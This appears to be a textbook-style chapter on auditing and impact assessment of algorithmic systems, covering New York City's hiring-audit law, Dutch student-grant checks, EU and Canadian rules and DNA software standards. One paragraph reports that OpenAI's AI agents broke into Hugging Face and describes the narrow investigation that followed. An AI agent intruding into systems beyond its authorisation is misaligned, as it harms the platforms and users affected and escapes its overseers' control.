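According to DataGuidance, the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had based its risk factors on "experience and common sense" without objective justification. In March 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination, meaning that an apparently neutral rule had put one group at a disadvantage. That November it decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand from the risk-based checks. Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025) put the expected repayments at €47 million for about 10,000 students, plus €14 million to administer them.

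In a letter to parliament in April 2026, the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science went further and accepted liability for the harm. It will offer €2,000 plus interest to each of the roughly 10,000 students who had to pay, and €500 to each of about 12,000 who had a home visit but no penalty. Those who had to pay can instead ask for an individual assessment of their losses. The scheme should cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and finish in 2030. Some of the money will go to students who did cheat, because the government treats all the evidence from these checks as unlawfully obtained. DUO itself will handle the claims, although some former students doubt it can be objective.

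This is an unusually complete case of accountability, with an explanation, a judgement and consequences. It was also slow, since the checks ran for more than ten years and some students will wait until 2030 for compensation.

### Paying the public to find problems

A company can also open its system to outside testers without selecting each one. Software companies have long run *bug bounties*, which reward people for reporting security flaws. In 2021 Twitter applied the idea to bias, after users noticed that its program for cropping photo previews seemed to favour some people over others. Twitter published the program's code at DEF CON, a hacker convention, and offered cash prizes to people who could demonstrate bias or other harm.

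A bounty lets many people examine the code directly and look for problems the company has not thought of. But participants in Twitter's bounty had no records of how the system had affected users, and Twitter decided which system to open and which findings won prizes. Raji and colleagues suggest that public bodies could run similar competitions. These bodies could then choose targets from the systems that attract the most complaints, including ones whose owners would not volunteer them.

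### Who pays, who asks and who publishes

DUO commissioned its own audit, which would normally be a reason for caution, but this audit had more protections than most. The data on origin came from an independent public body, journalists had already drawn attention to the problem, and the findings went to parliament.

Evidence from other industries shows that how auditors are paid affects their findings. Raji and colleagues describe a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common fund instead of by the firm they were inspecting. Car owners who can choose where to have their cars' emissions tested tend to avoid strict stations, which gives stations a reason to be lenient. Stations with more opportunities to sell drivers other services were also more likely to pass cars that should have failed. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen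 had a similar conflict of interest because it earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron, which overstated its profits by $1.5 billion.

Familiarity can have the same effect. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected before. Evidence is mixed on whether making companies change auditors helps, because a new auditor has to learn how the company works. This could be a serious drawback in audits of machine learning systems, since an auditor may need months just to understand a large platform's data.

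The company can also influence the questions, as Pymetrics did when it helped to frame those for the audit of its own product. Even without such influence, a vague question is easy to answer favourably. Raji and colleagues suggest replacing "Is there bias?" with a more specific question, such as whether an advertising platform violates a particular part of the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in US housing.

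A recent investigation of OpenAI shows how access and independence can both fall short. After the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, this was the only external investigation. It covered seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The public still learned facts it would not otherwise have had, but readers cannot tell what other questions might have uncovered.

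Many audits never become public. *Who Audits the Auditors?* asked 43 auditors for a link to their methods, but only seven supplied any documentation and only four linked to results. Several said that confidentiality agreements prevented them. Yet 82% of respondents thought the law should require some disclosure. They were almost evenly split between full publication and a summary of the main figures.

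Publication matters because auditors usually cannot force a company to act. In the same survey, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the company did not make, and 65% said companies would not commit to fixing problems by a set date. Some interviewees said company lawyers preferred not to look for discrimination so that the company could deny knowing about it. Auditors who depend on such a client for their next contract have little reason to press it on these matters.

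Raji and colleagues conclude that a regulator or accreditation body should choose the auditor, or a central fund should pay the auditor. Like Raji's plan for certifying auditors, their proposal includes an oversight board. They would model it on the one the US created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. The board could punish auditors who break its rules and ban them from selling other services to the companies they audit. This is a sensible response to the evidence, though most of that evidence comes from fields such as pollution and accounting, where auditors largely agree on what to measure.

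### Meeting the standard but missing the point

An independent auditor with good access still needs a standard with specific requirements. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines the standard for software that US crime laboratories use to analyse DNA. A crime-scene sample may contain DNA from several people, and the software calculates how much more probable the evidence is if the suspect is one of them than if the suspect is not. Each laboratory must test the software before using it in real cases, and these tests should establish which kinds of sample it can analyse reliably.

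The answer can determine whether a jury sees the evidence. In two federal cases, courts excluded the software's results because the samples were outside the range the laboratory had tested. In another, a court counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting the evidence.

The researchers studied five laboratory reports on STRmix, one of the two leading products. They found that all five could count as compliant, but no laboratory used the failures it had observed to limit the kinds of sample it would analyse. In one laboratory's tests, the software missed true contributors in up to 16% of cases and wrongly included other people in up to 1.3%. The laboratory reported that the software had performed "as expected", but it had not said beforehand what performance would be acceptable.

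Some tests also left out the human user. An analyst has to tell the software how many people's DNA is in the sample, and a wrong number can distort the result. In one laboratory's tests, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 samples that contained DNA from five people. Two other laboratories gave the software the correct number in their tests, which an analyst in a real case would not know.

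The standard's wording permitted all this. Laboratories are to "address" accuracy, "consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors and carry out "sufficient" studies, but the standard does not define "sufficient". One laboratory tested the software's consistency on eight samples and another on one.

The researchers read the standard as permissively as possible, and an official assessor might be stricter. Only one report claimed compliance, and three were older than the standard, which dates from 2020. The sample shows that the gaps exist, but not how often laboratories exploit them. The remedy is fairly simple, because a standard can require auditors to state in advance what counts as failure, test the people and the software together, and say what the user must stop doing if the system fails. For a hiring tool, that might mean naming the lowest acceptable impact ratio before the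 test, and suspending the tool for any job where the result is below it.

### European and Californian law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires annual independent audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must first assess the risks that their services and algorithms create, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections or public health (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, 2024). An outside auditor then checks whether the company has met its obligations.

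The company chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that Raji and colleagues warn about. To limit the damage, the Act requires that auditors have not sold the company related non-audit services in the previous year, do not audit it for more than ten years in a row and do not accept a fee that depends on the result. If the auditor recommends changes, the company has a month to adopt them or explain why not. The company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, but can remove confidential information.

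The Act also lets researchers investigate platforms independently. They must belong to a research organisation and apply to a national regulator with a specific project on the risks a large platform creates. If the regulator approves them as *vetted researchers*, the platform has to provide the data or offer an effective alternative. The company does not choose the investigator or the question, but journalists with no link to a research organisation cannot use this route.

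Terzis and colleagues fear that large traditional audit firms will dominate the new market and reduce ambitious methods to routine checks, with subcontractors doing much of the work on tight deadlines. The DNA laboratories give some reason for this concern, since several of their reports had much the same structure and wording, partly because the software's developer had supplied a template.

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026, and a registry of auditors is due by 1 January 2029. A registry could help clients and the public check who is behind an audit, but it does not by itself require any company to be audited. New York City's hiring rule, by contrast, requires an audit by an independent auditor.

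*Who Audits the Auditors?* surveyed 152 experts, who ranked laws requiring audits first among 13 possible policies and formal accreditation of auditors near the bottom. But Raji and colleagues found some form of accreditation in every audit system they studied where the company selects and pays its own auditor. If lawmakers let companies choose their auditors, they will probably need a way to exclude auditors who abuse that arrangement.

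## Bias audits required by law: New York City's hiring rule

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial software, as Wright, Muenster and colleagues note in *Null Compliance* (2024). The city passed it in 2021 and, after two postponements, began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. Employers may use certain hiring or promotion tools only if an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. Employers choose and pay their own auditors, and the city doesn't vet them.

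### Which tools need an audit

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them. According to its guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers only tools that use machine learning or similar methods to make a prediction or classification, and that "substantially" assist or replace human judgement. The department considers the second condition met only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

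Suppose two employers use the same scoring tool to shortlist applicants. One gives the score 40% of the weight and gives 30% each to the application form and a recruiter's opinion, so it needs an audit. The other weighs all three equally, so it doesn't need one, although its applicants may face the same bias. Applicants cannot see these weights, and Wright and colleagues point out that the same person could be protected by an audit at one employer but not at another.

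The law covers screening at any stage of hiring for jobs based at least partly in a New York City office, and for remote jobs attached to one. It does not cover software that searches CV databases or invites people to apply, because those people are not yet candidates. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) summarises interviews and public comments collected by Groves and colleagues, which show that industry lobbying influenced the definition of a covered tool and the decision to leave out age, disability and pregnancy.

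### What the auditor calculates

An auditor counts as independent if they do not work for the employer or the developer, had no part in making, selling or using the tool, and have no financial interest in either company. The employer can still pay for the audit, and a developer can commission one for its customers to use. Researchers call these second-party audits. The legal duty falls only on the employer, which usually leases the tool and cannot inspect how it works. The auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed often had serious trouble getting the data they thought they needed. They also worried that the law was vague enough to let bad actors pick favourable data or comply in form only.

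The auditor calculates each group's selection rate if the tool selects applicants or sorts them into classes. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead calculates a *scoring rate*, the share of each group that scores above the median of everyone in the sample. The auditor then uses these rates to calculate impact ratios for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of sex and racial or ethnic category, so a full audit contains 23 ratios.

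The median is a convenient cut-off, but few employers use it. Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply for a job, and recruiters read only the 500 highest-scoring applications. If 2,500 men and 2,500 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But the top 500 could still consist of 350 men and 150 women, which would mean selection rates of 7% for men and 3% for women, and an impact ratio of 0.43.

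The auditor can also leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. With 10,000 applicants, that could exclude a group of 199 people, which is large enough to reveal a big disparity. But the auditor has to report a ratio for a group of ten if there are only 500 applicants, even though a group that small is almost uninformative. A threshold based on the number of people in a group would have made more sense.

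Auditors normally have to use *historical data*, meaning records of how the tool assessed real applicants. They may combine records from several employers, even if the employers were hiring for different kinds of job. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some of its own records or is using the tool for the first time. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data instead. DCWP has set no standard for statistical significance and no requirements for test data, except that the auditor must explain where the data came from.

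### Publication without a pass mark

The employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website, or link to one. The summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, their selection or scoring rates, the impact ratios and the number of applicants whose category is unknown. The employer must also state when it began using the tool. It must give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice, but a general notice on its website is enough.

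The notice must tell applicants how to request a reasonable accommodation, for instance for a disability, but Wright and colleagues note that the employer need not offer a human assessment unless another law requires it. Otherwise, an applicant who objects to the tool can only look for a job elsewhere.

Local Law 144 sets no result that an audit must reach, so an employer whose audit shows an impact ratio of 0.3 can publish that result and keep using the tool without breaking the law. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and DCWP refers complaints about discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

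Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasted a year could cost up to $547,500. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant, which makes the total fine hard to predict. Applicants cannot sue under this law, but Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination lawsuit can cost an employer far more than the fine. Since a published ratio of 0.5 could help a plaintiff bring such a lawsuit, an employer with bad results may prefer risking the fine to publishing them.

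### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

About five months after enforcement began, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

Nobody could tell from their websites whether the roughly 95% of employers with no visible audit report were breaking the law. Some may have used no such tool, or may have decided that their way of using it fell outside the law's definition. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, sent their notices by email or put the report on an obscure page. Some may have had an audit and chosen not to publish it.

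Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for cases where an investigator finds no audit report and cannot tell whether the law applies to the employer. Such an employer may or may not have broken the law, so the researchers could count the employers that complied, but not the ones that broke it.

Null compliance also makes the published results hard to interpret. According to Gerchick and colleagues, the reports the students found contained 386 impact ratios, and 96% of them were above 0.8. This could mean that hiring tools are mostly fair by this measure or that employers with worse results kept them private, and a survey of published audits cannot distinguish between the two.

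### What the audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, searched for audits from July 2023 to November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering a particular tool and position. These came from about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, though not all such software falls under the law.

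In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study, in which 96% of ratios met the threshold. If an audit has 23 ratios, and each independently has a 4% chance of being below 0.8, the chance that at least one is below is 1 − 0.96²³, or about 61%. Real ratios are not independent and many audits omit some groups, but the calculation shows how the same kind of evidence can look reassuring when reported by ratio and alarming when reported by audit.

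All of the low ratios appeared when auditors compared racial groups or combinations of race and sex, and none came from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a tool favoured white applicants over a non-white group by more than the four-fifths rule allows. The remaining cases showed no clear pattern.

Auditors did not even calculate impact ratios the same way. The ratio should never exceed 1, because the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Some auditors had divided by the rate of a different group, which can make the tool look less biased. If the highest rate is 60% and the auditor divides by 50% instead, a group with a rate of 42% gets a ratio of 0.84 when it should get 0.70.

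Fewer reports, about 16%, relied on test data, but this was more troubling. In at least one case, the auditor made up applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores will be about equal for every group, however biased the tool is, so such an audit can't detect bias in the tool. Another set of test data produced identical selection rates for all groups.

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, but pooling data from several employers could hide the results at any one of them. Suppose an employer's tool selects 100 of 500 men and 50 of 500 women, an impact ratio of 0.5. The auditor combines these records with those of other employers, whose tools selected 1,900 of 9,500 men and 1,900 of 9,500 women. The pooled selection rates are 20% for men and 19.5% for women, so the employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.975.

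Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the screening company HireVue that appeared to contain some of the same results. DCI Consulting Group conducted all of these audits. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers, which could explain the overlap, but a person applying to JetBlue would want to see results for JetBlue's own applicants.

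The job was also unclear in 62% of the audits. This matters because bias can vary by position, as Bommasani and colleagues found. The law requires the date when the employer began using the tool, but it was missing from 86% of the audits.

Some employers did not keep up the annual audits, or did so only in name. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the new reports seemed to use data from the same period as the old ones. Employers also replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address, so the public could compare them only if somebody had saved a copy.

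### Applicants whose group is unknown

Auditors can calculate ratios only for applicants whose race and sex are on record, and the city does not allow them to use software to infer missing data. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants. In several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these gaps could affect audit results. Suppose a tool selects 40 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and the highest selection rate for any group is 50%. The auditor reports an impact ratio of 40% divided by 50%, or 0.80. But another 20 applicants did not state their group. If all 20 belong to this group, the true ratio could be as low as 0.67 if the tool rejected them all (40 of 120 selected, or 33%), or as high as 1.00 if it selected them all (60 of 120, or 50%).

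More generally, if a tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known members and there are *x* unknown applicants, then

s/(n + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

Dividing both limits by the highest group's rate gives the range for the impact ratio. Calculated this way, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. This figure is deliberately cautious because it assumes, for each group in turn, that all the unknown applicants belong to that group, even though the same 20 people cannot all be Black and all be Asian.

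The researchers also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants fall into the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. If the group in the example made up a quarter of the known applicants, it would gain five of the 20. Its selection rate would lie between 40/105 and 45/105, and its impact ratio between 0.76 and 0.86. On this assumption, 28% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers doubted that the assumption would hold in practice, and people who decline to state their race may well differ from those who state it.

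Each percentage is the share of ratios that could be below 0.8 given the published figures, not an estimate of how many tools fall below it. The calculation also keeps the highest group's rate fixed, although unknown applicants could change that rate too.

Auditors could often narrow the range with little extra work, because they know what the tool decided about the unknown applicants. Suppose it selected eight of the 20 and rejected 12. In the worst case for the group, all 12 rejected applicants belong to it and none of the eight selected ones do, which gives 40 of 112 and a ratio of 0.71. In the best case, all eight selected applicants belong to it and none of the rejected ones do, which gives 48 of 108 and a ratio of 0.89. This range is nearly half as wide as the original 0.67 to 1.00. Local Law 144 requires auditors to count the unknown applicants but not to report how many the tool selected.

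### What the city did to enforce the law

DCWP relied mainly on complaints. In June 2025 its then commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Mayuga described an "education-first approach" and said there had been few complaints.

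The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published a report in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had received only two complaints about hiring tools in that period, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. The auditors tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's telephone line for public services. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of these test calls were misdirected and never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

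That last detail comes from *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, which Timko and Schmidt wrote for DCI, the auditing firm that produced the HireVue reports. DCI sells these audits, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement, but its account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

Even if the telephone line had worked, the low number of complaints would be weak evidence that employers were complying. Applicants who receive no notice have no reason to suspect that a tool was involved, and any who do suspect it cannot know whether the employer's use meets the legal definition.

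DCWP reviewed 32 companies that earlier researchers had identified as publishing audits, and it found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, though none was a legal finding. They concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and publication. Because all 32 companies had published something, the comparison did not cover employers that had ignored the law completely.

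The department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office about these decisions, though it could have done both. The Comptroller also found that the department could investigate without a complaint but rarely did. Wright and colleagues had mistakenly understood the law to give the department no such power.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking, technical help with reviewing audits, and checks on whether employers renewed them each year. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had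 found. These refusals considerably weaken its point about non-compliance, since a department that does not look for violations is unlikely to have evidence of many.

Soon afterwards, in early 2026, Samuel Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner, and the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, expanded its budget and staff. That October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, the law firm WilmerHale's warning to clients, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), described a much more aggressive agency with a new research and analytics division, and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools.

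So far, the results have come from enforcing other rules. In an April speech, *Remarks as Prepared* (2026), Levine cited nearly $5 million recovered from Uber and two other delivery companies for underpaid workers, and nearly $2 million for workers whose employers had broken scheduling rules. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published in 2025. The Comptroller described such actions as rare and poorly documented, and no fine under the law appears to have become public by late 2026.

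The city council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. A bill introduced the same year would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP, with an online complaint portal and a duty to recommend enforcement.

### Public data or false comfort

The best defence of Local Law 144 is that it made public information that employers had almost always kept to themselves. Before 2023, outsiders had no comparable collection of results from hiring tools in use. Gerchick and colleagues could calculate their ranges only because the law requires employers to publish the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown, and they have released their data. The Comptroller could check DCWP's work because the reports were public.

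The published ratios matter more now that federal agencies no longer act on unequal effects alone, because they may give private plaintiffs a starting point for a case. However, the audits do not record who was qualified for the job, so they cannot show whether the tool made more mistakes about one group than another.

The charge that the law gives false comfort is also well supported. When enforcement began, news outlets told readers that companies would have to prove their software was not sexist or racist, which the law has never required. Gerchick and colleagues found a dashboard that rated a tool green on every measure, based entirely on test data. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool. Seeing such a report is probably worse for a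 job seeker than seeing none.

The two arguments concern different readers. Researchers with months to study the audits together have learned a good deal, mostly about how audits go wrong, but an applicant who reads one employer's audit learns very little about that employer. Wright and colleagues say the law was meant to let job seekers make informed choices and give employers a reason to use fairer tools. There is no good evidence that either has happened, and Wright's team considers it impossible to tell from the published reports whether discrimination has gone up or down.

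### How researchers would change the law

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws, each in response to a problem they met in New York.

| Problem | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Finding the reports took hundreds of hours | Employers file audits with the regulator, which posts them on one public website |
| New reports replaced old ones | Employers keep every past audit available |
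| Formats varied and basic facts were missing | A standard machine-readable format gives the tool's version, date of first use and data period |
| Audits covered only race and sex | Auditors also examine traits such as age, disability and pregnancy |
| Auditors could not get the data they needed | The law gives auditors wider access, for example to run tests remotely without copying the model |
| Ratios ignored unknown applicants | Auditors report results for these applicants and a range for each ratio |
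| The median hid employers' real cut-offs, and pooling hid their results | Auditors measure gaps across the whole range of scores and explain how they combined data |
| Auditors invented their own verdicts | Published guidelines set out how to reach a conclusion |
| Nobody could see who acted on the results | Reports name who reviewed them and explain how the company makes changes |
| Employers had little to fear from ignoring the law | Employers register an audit before using a tool, and the regulator visibly penalises those that don't |

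The researchers admit that many of these changes would be difficult, and that all ten together would probably not be enough. Registration, for instance, would not end null compliance, because an employer that considers itself outside the law would have no audit to register. Legislators could close that gap by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses scoring or screening software and how much weight it gives the output. A false declaration would give the regulator a specific statement to investigate.

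Deciding what a bad result should lead to is harder. In the April speech, which was mainly about companies that use personal data to set individual prices, Levine rejected the idea that "the solution to vast power asymmetries is more disclosure" and praised firm rules such as minimum pay for delivery workers. An equivalent rule for hiring tools might ban any tool with an impact ratio below 0.8. More than half of the published audits would fail it, some because of chance results in small groups, and employers would have a stronger reason to pool their data or use invented applicants. A rule could instead require an employer whose tool has a low ratio to find the cause, look for a less discriminatory tool and publish its findings. That would still demand far more of employers than Local Law 144 does, and the regulator would need to be able to tell a serious explanation from an excuse.

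## Impact assessments: predicting harm and assigning responsibility

New York's bias audits examine a tool's past results for a few groups. An impact assessment should start earlier and cover more. Most assessments involve roughly the steps in this table, which uses the example of a benefits office that plans to flag claims for investigation.

| Step | What the office might write |
|---|---|
| Describe the use | The tool will score 50,000 claims a year, and officials will investigate the 5,000 with the highest scores |
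| Identify the people affected | Claimants and their families, especially people who find the form hard to read and make honest mistakes |
| Judge likelihood and severity | About 1,000 of the investigated claims will be correct, and those claimants will get no money for the six weeks an investigation takes |
| Choose measures | Keep paying claimants until an official has found an overpayment |
| Assign responsibility | The head of claims answers complaints and can switch the tool off |
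| Publish | Put the assessment on the office's website before the tool goes live |
| Revisit | After six months, compare the forecast with the number of people wrongly investigated |

The office could have used a fairness metric to find out how many people with correct claims it was going to investigate, but the metric would not have shown that these people would go six weeks without money. The best remedy here is to change the payment rules rather than the model.

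The last step matters because assessors can study what the system actually caused only after launch. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* explains that before launch, they have to rely on earlier uses of similar systems, test results and design records. If the office never returns to its forecast of 1,000 people, it may not notice that the real number was 3,000.

### Environmental, privacy and human-rights roots

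Impact assessment goes back to the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. As Selbst explains in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the law also covered private projects that needed federal money or permits, and governments and companies later copied the method for privacy, human rights, policing and other subjects. Privacy assessments concentrate on what an organisation does with personal information. Human-rights assessments start with the people a project affects and identify which of their rights it threatens.

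The 1969 act set ambitious goals for the environment, but in 1980 the Supreme Court called it "essentially procedural". An agency has to consider the damage a project will do, but can then go ahead anyway. Selbst thinks a court could read a law on algorithmic assessments the same way, and advises planning as if such a law would regulate only the procedure.

The best-known early proposal for assessing the impact of algorithms, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), would have given outsiders a chance to intervene. Public agencies would review a system before acquiring it and disclose their plans. The public could then comment, followed by a period for challenges based on due process, the legal right to fair treatment by the government. Agencies would have to renew their assessments. The schemes governments later adopted have mostly kept the review and dropped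 the period for challenges.

### Canada's questionnaire and score

Canada's federal government turned the impact assessment into a questionnaire that produces a score. The requirement to complete it took effect in April 2019. It applies to any system, tool or statistical model that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, according to a Government of Canada guide (2025). The officials in charge call the questionnaire a work in progress, and the World Privacy Forum (2024) describes how they have revised its criteria and scoring.

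The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, describes a version with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The table shows the maximum risk score in each area, with invented scores for the benefits office's tool.

| Area | Questions | Maximum score | Benefits tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project, including the reasons for automation | 10 | 22 | 14 |
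| System, including who built it | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm, including whether anyone can explain its outputs | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact on rights, health, income and the environment | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 29 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 95 |

The office's benefits tool scores 95 out of 169, or 56%, which puts it at Level III (high impact). Level I (little or no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) covers 26% to 50%, Level III covers 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) covers anything above that.

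At every level, a department must consult its lawyers, test and monitor the system's outcomes, and give people a way to challenge decisions. Other duties, including peer review and human involvement, become stricter as the level rises. Under the original 2019 rules, a system at Level I or II could make decisions without a person, but a person had to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. A Level IV system also needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

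The other 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, can lower the score. They cover whom the department consulted, how it checks its data, how it protects privacy and how people can appeal. A department that earns at least 80% of these points can deduct 15% from its risk score. Suppose the benefits office earns 61 points, or 79%. Its risk score stays at 95. With one more point, its risk score would fall to about 81, or 48% of the maximum, and the tool would drop to Level II. Under the 2019 rules, the office could then have automated the final decision.

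The deduction can move a system out of the top level. A tool with 76% of the risk points belongs at Level IV, but the deduction reduces its score to 85% of that, or about 65%, which is Level III. Only a tool with more than about 89% of the risk points is sure to stay at Level IV.

Another problem is that departments must select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is suitably strict for questions about safeguards, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot describe, but it lets a department get a lower risk score by knowing less. If the benefits office could not answer questions worth 12 of its 95 points, its score would fall to 83, or 49%, and it would reach Level II without any safeguards. A cautious scheme would give unanswered risk questions the highest score until the department found the answers.

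The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. They must then publish the final results on a government website. They must also update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. Only a new assessment can change a system's level, so carrying out the measures required at Level III does not move it to Level II.

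The department that wants the system fills in the assessment. It may have to provide evidence for its answers on request, and the Secretariat oversees compliance, but the instructions set no period for the public to object before the system launches.

Early compliance was poor. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites a Globe and Mail report that departments had submitted only one assessment, from the Treasury Board itself. Selbst cites a 2021 article in the same newspaper in which the privacy commissioner said the defence department had skirted the rules. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* later listed the directive's scope, periodic review, peer review and the timing of publication among the challenges.

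As with New York's audits, outsiders cannot tell how many departments comply by counting published assessments. But Canada at least has a public register of federal AI systems, so they can look for registered systems that make decisions about people and have no published assessment.

### Who decides what counts as an impact

Canada's questionnaire gives slightly more weight to data than to effects on people. A system that got every available point for its impact and type of decision, and none elsewhere, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, which is Level II. No real system would score zero in the other areas, but a simple tool could do serious harm and still get a moderate score. The Dutch rules for selecting student-grant recipients, for example, used just three facts about each student.

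*Assembling Accountability*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, argues that somebody always has to define impacts and decide how to measure them. It therefore calls impacts "evaluative constructs". In its hiring example, the impact might be a difference between men's and women's error rates, while the harm is that someone unfairly loses a job. The assessment records the difference in error rates, which doesn't necessarily track the harm.

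An assessor who measures a facial recognition system's accuracy by group will probably find the risk that police arrest an innocent person after a wrong match. But even a perfectly accurate system can deter people from attending a protest, and error rates don't measure this.

Data & Society compared assessments from several fields and identified ten components they all share, including who carries them out, whether the public can see and influence them, and how people get redress. It found that no existing scheme for algorithms adequately addressed all ten. It recommended keeping the measured impacts as close as possible to real harms and letting a wide range of people help design the process, but deliberately offered no standard form.

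This account of how assessments can miss what matters is convincing, but it doesn't show that every way of measuring impact is equally arbitrary. The hospital algorithm that predicted costs looked fair until researchers compared its scores with patients' health, which was clearly closer to what the programme was for. Canada also publishes the areas it assesses and their maximum scores, so anyone who thinks 52 points for effects on people is too few can say so.

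### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain deployers to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment*, which does not use a score, before they first use a high-risk system. Amendments in 2026 postponed the Act's duties for such systems until December 2027, as ECNL's *AI Omnibus* explains. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text.

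Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, have to assess most of the sensitive uses that the Act lists, but not critical infrastructure such as power and water supply. Any deployer has to assess a system that judges people's creditworthiness or that assesses risk and sets prices for life or health insurance. Most private employers don't have to assess their hiring tools, although the Act treats these tools as high-risk. A city council that uses software to screen 10,000 job applicants must therefore carry out an assessment, while a supermarket that screens the same number with the same software need not.

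The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must then use information from the developer to identify the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also describe the human oversight and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the deployer must abandon its plan, and the article's list does not include consulting the people affected. Another article requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. A frank assessment could give them that reason, so a cautious legal department has a motive to keep the wording mild.

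In similar cases, a deployer can rely on an earlier assessment or on one done by the developer. This saves work, but a developer knows little about a particular office's claimants or what happens to them during an investigation. If the deployer considers any part of the assessment out of date, it has to update that part.

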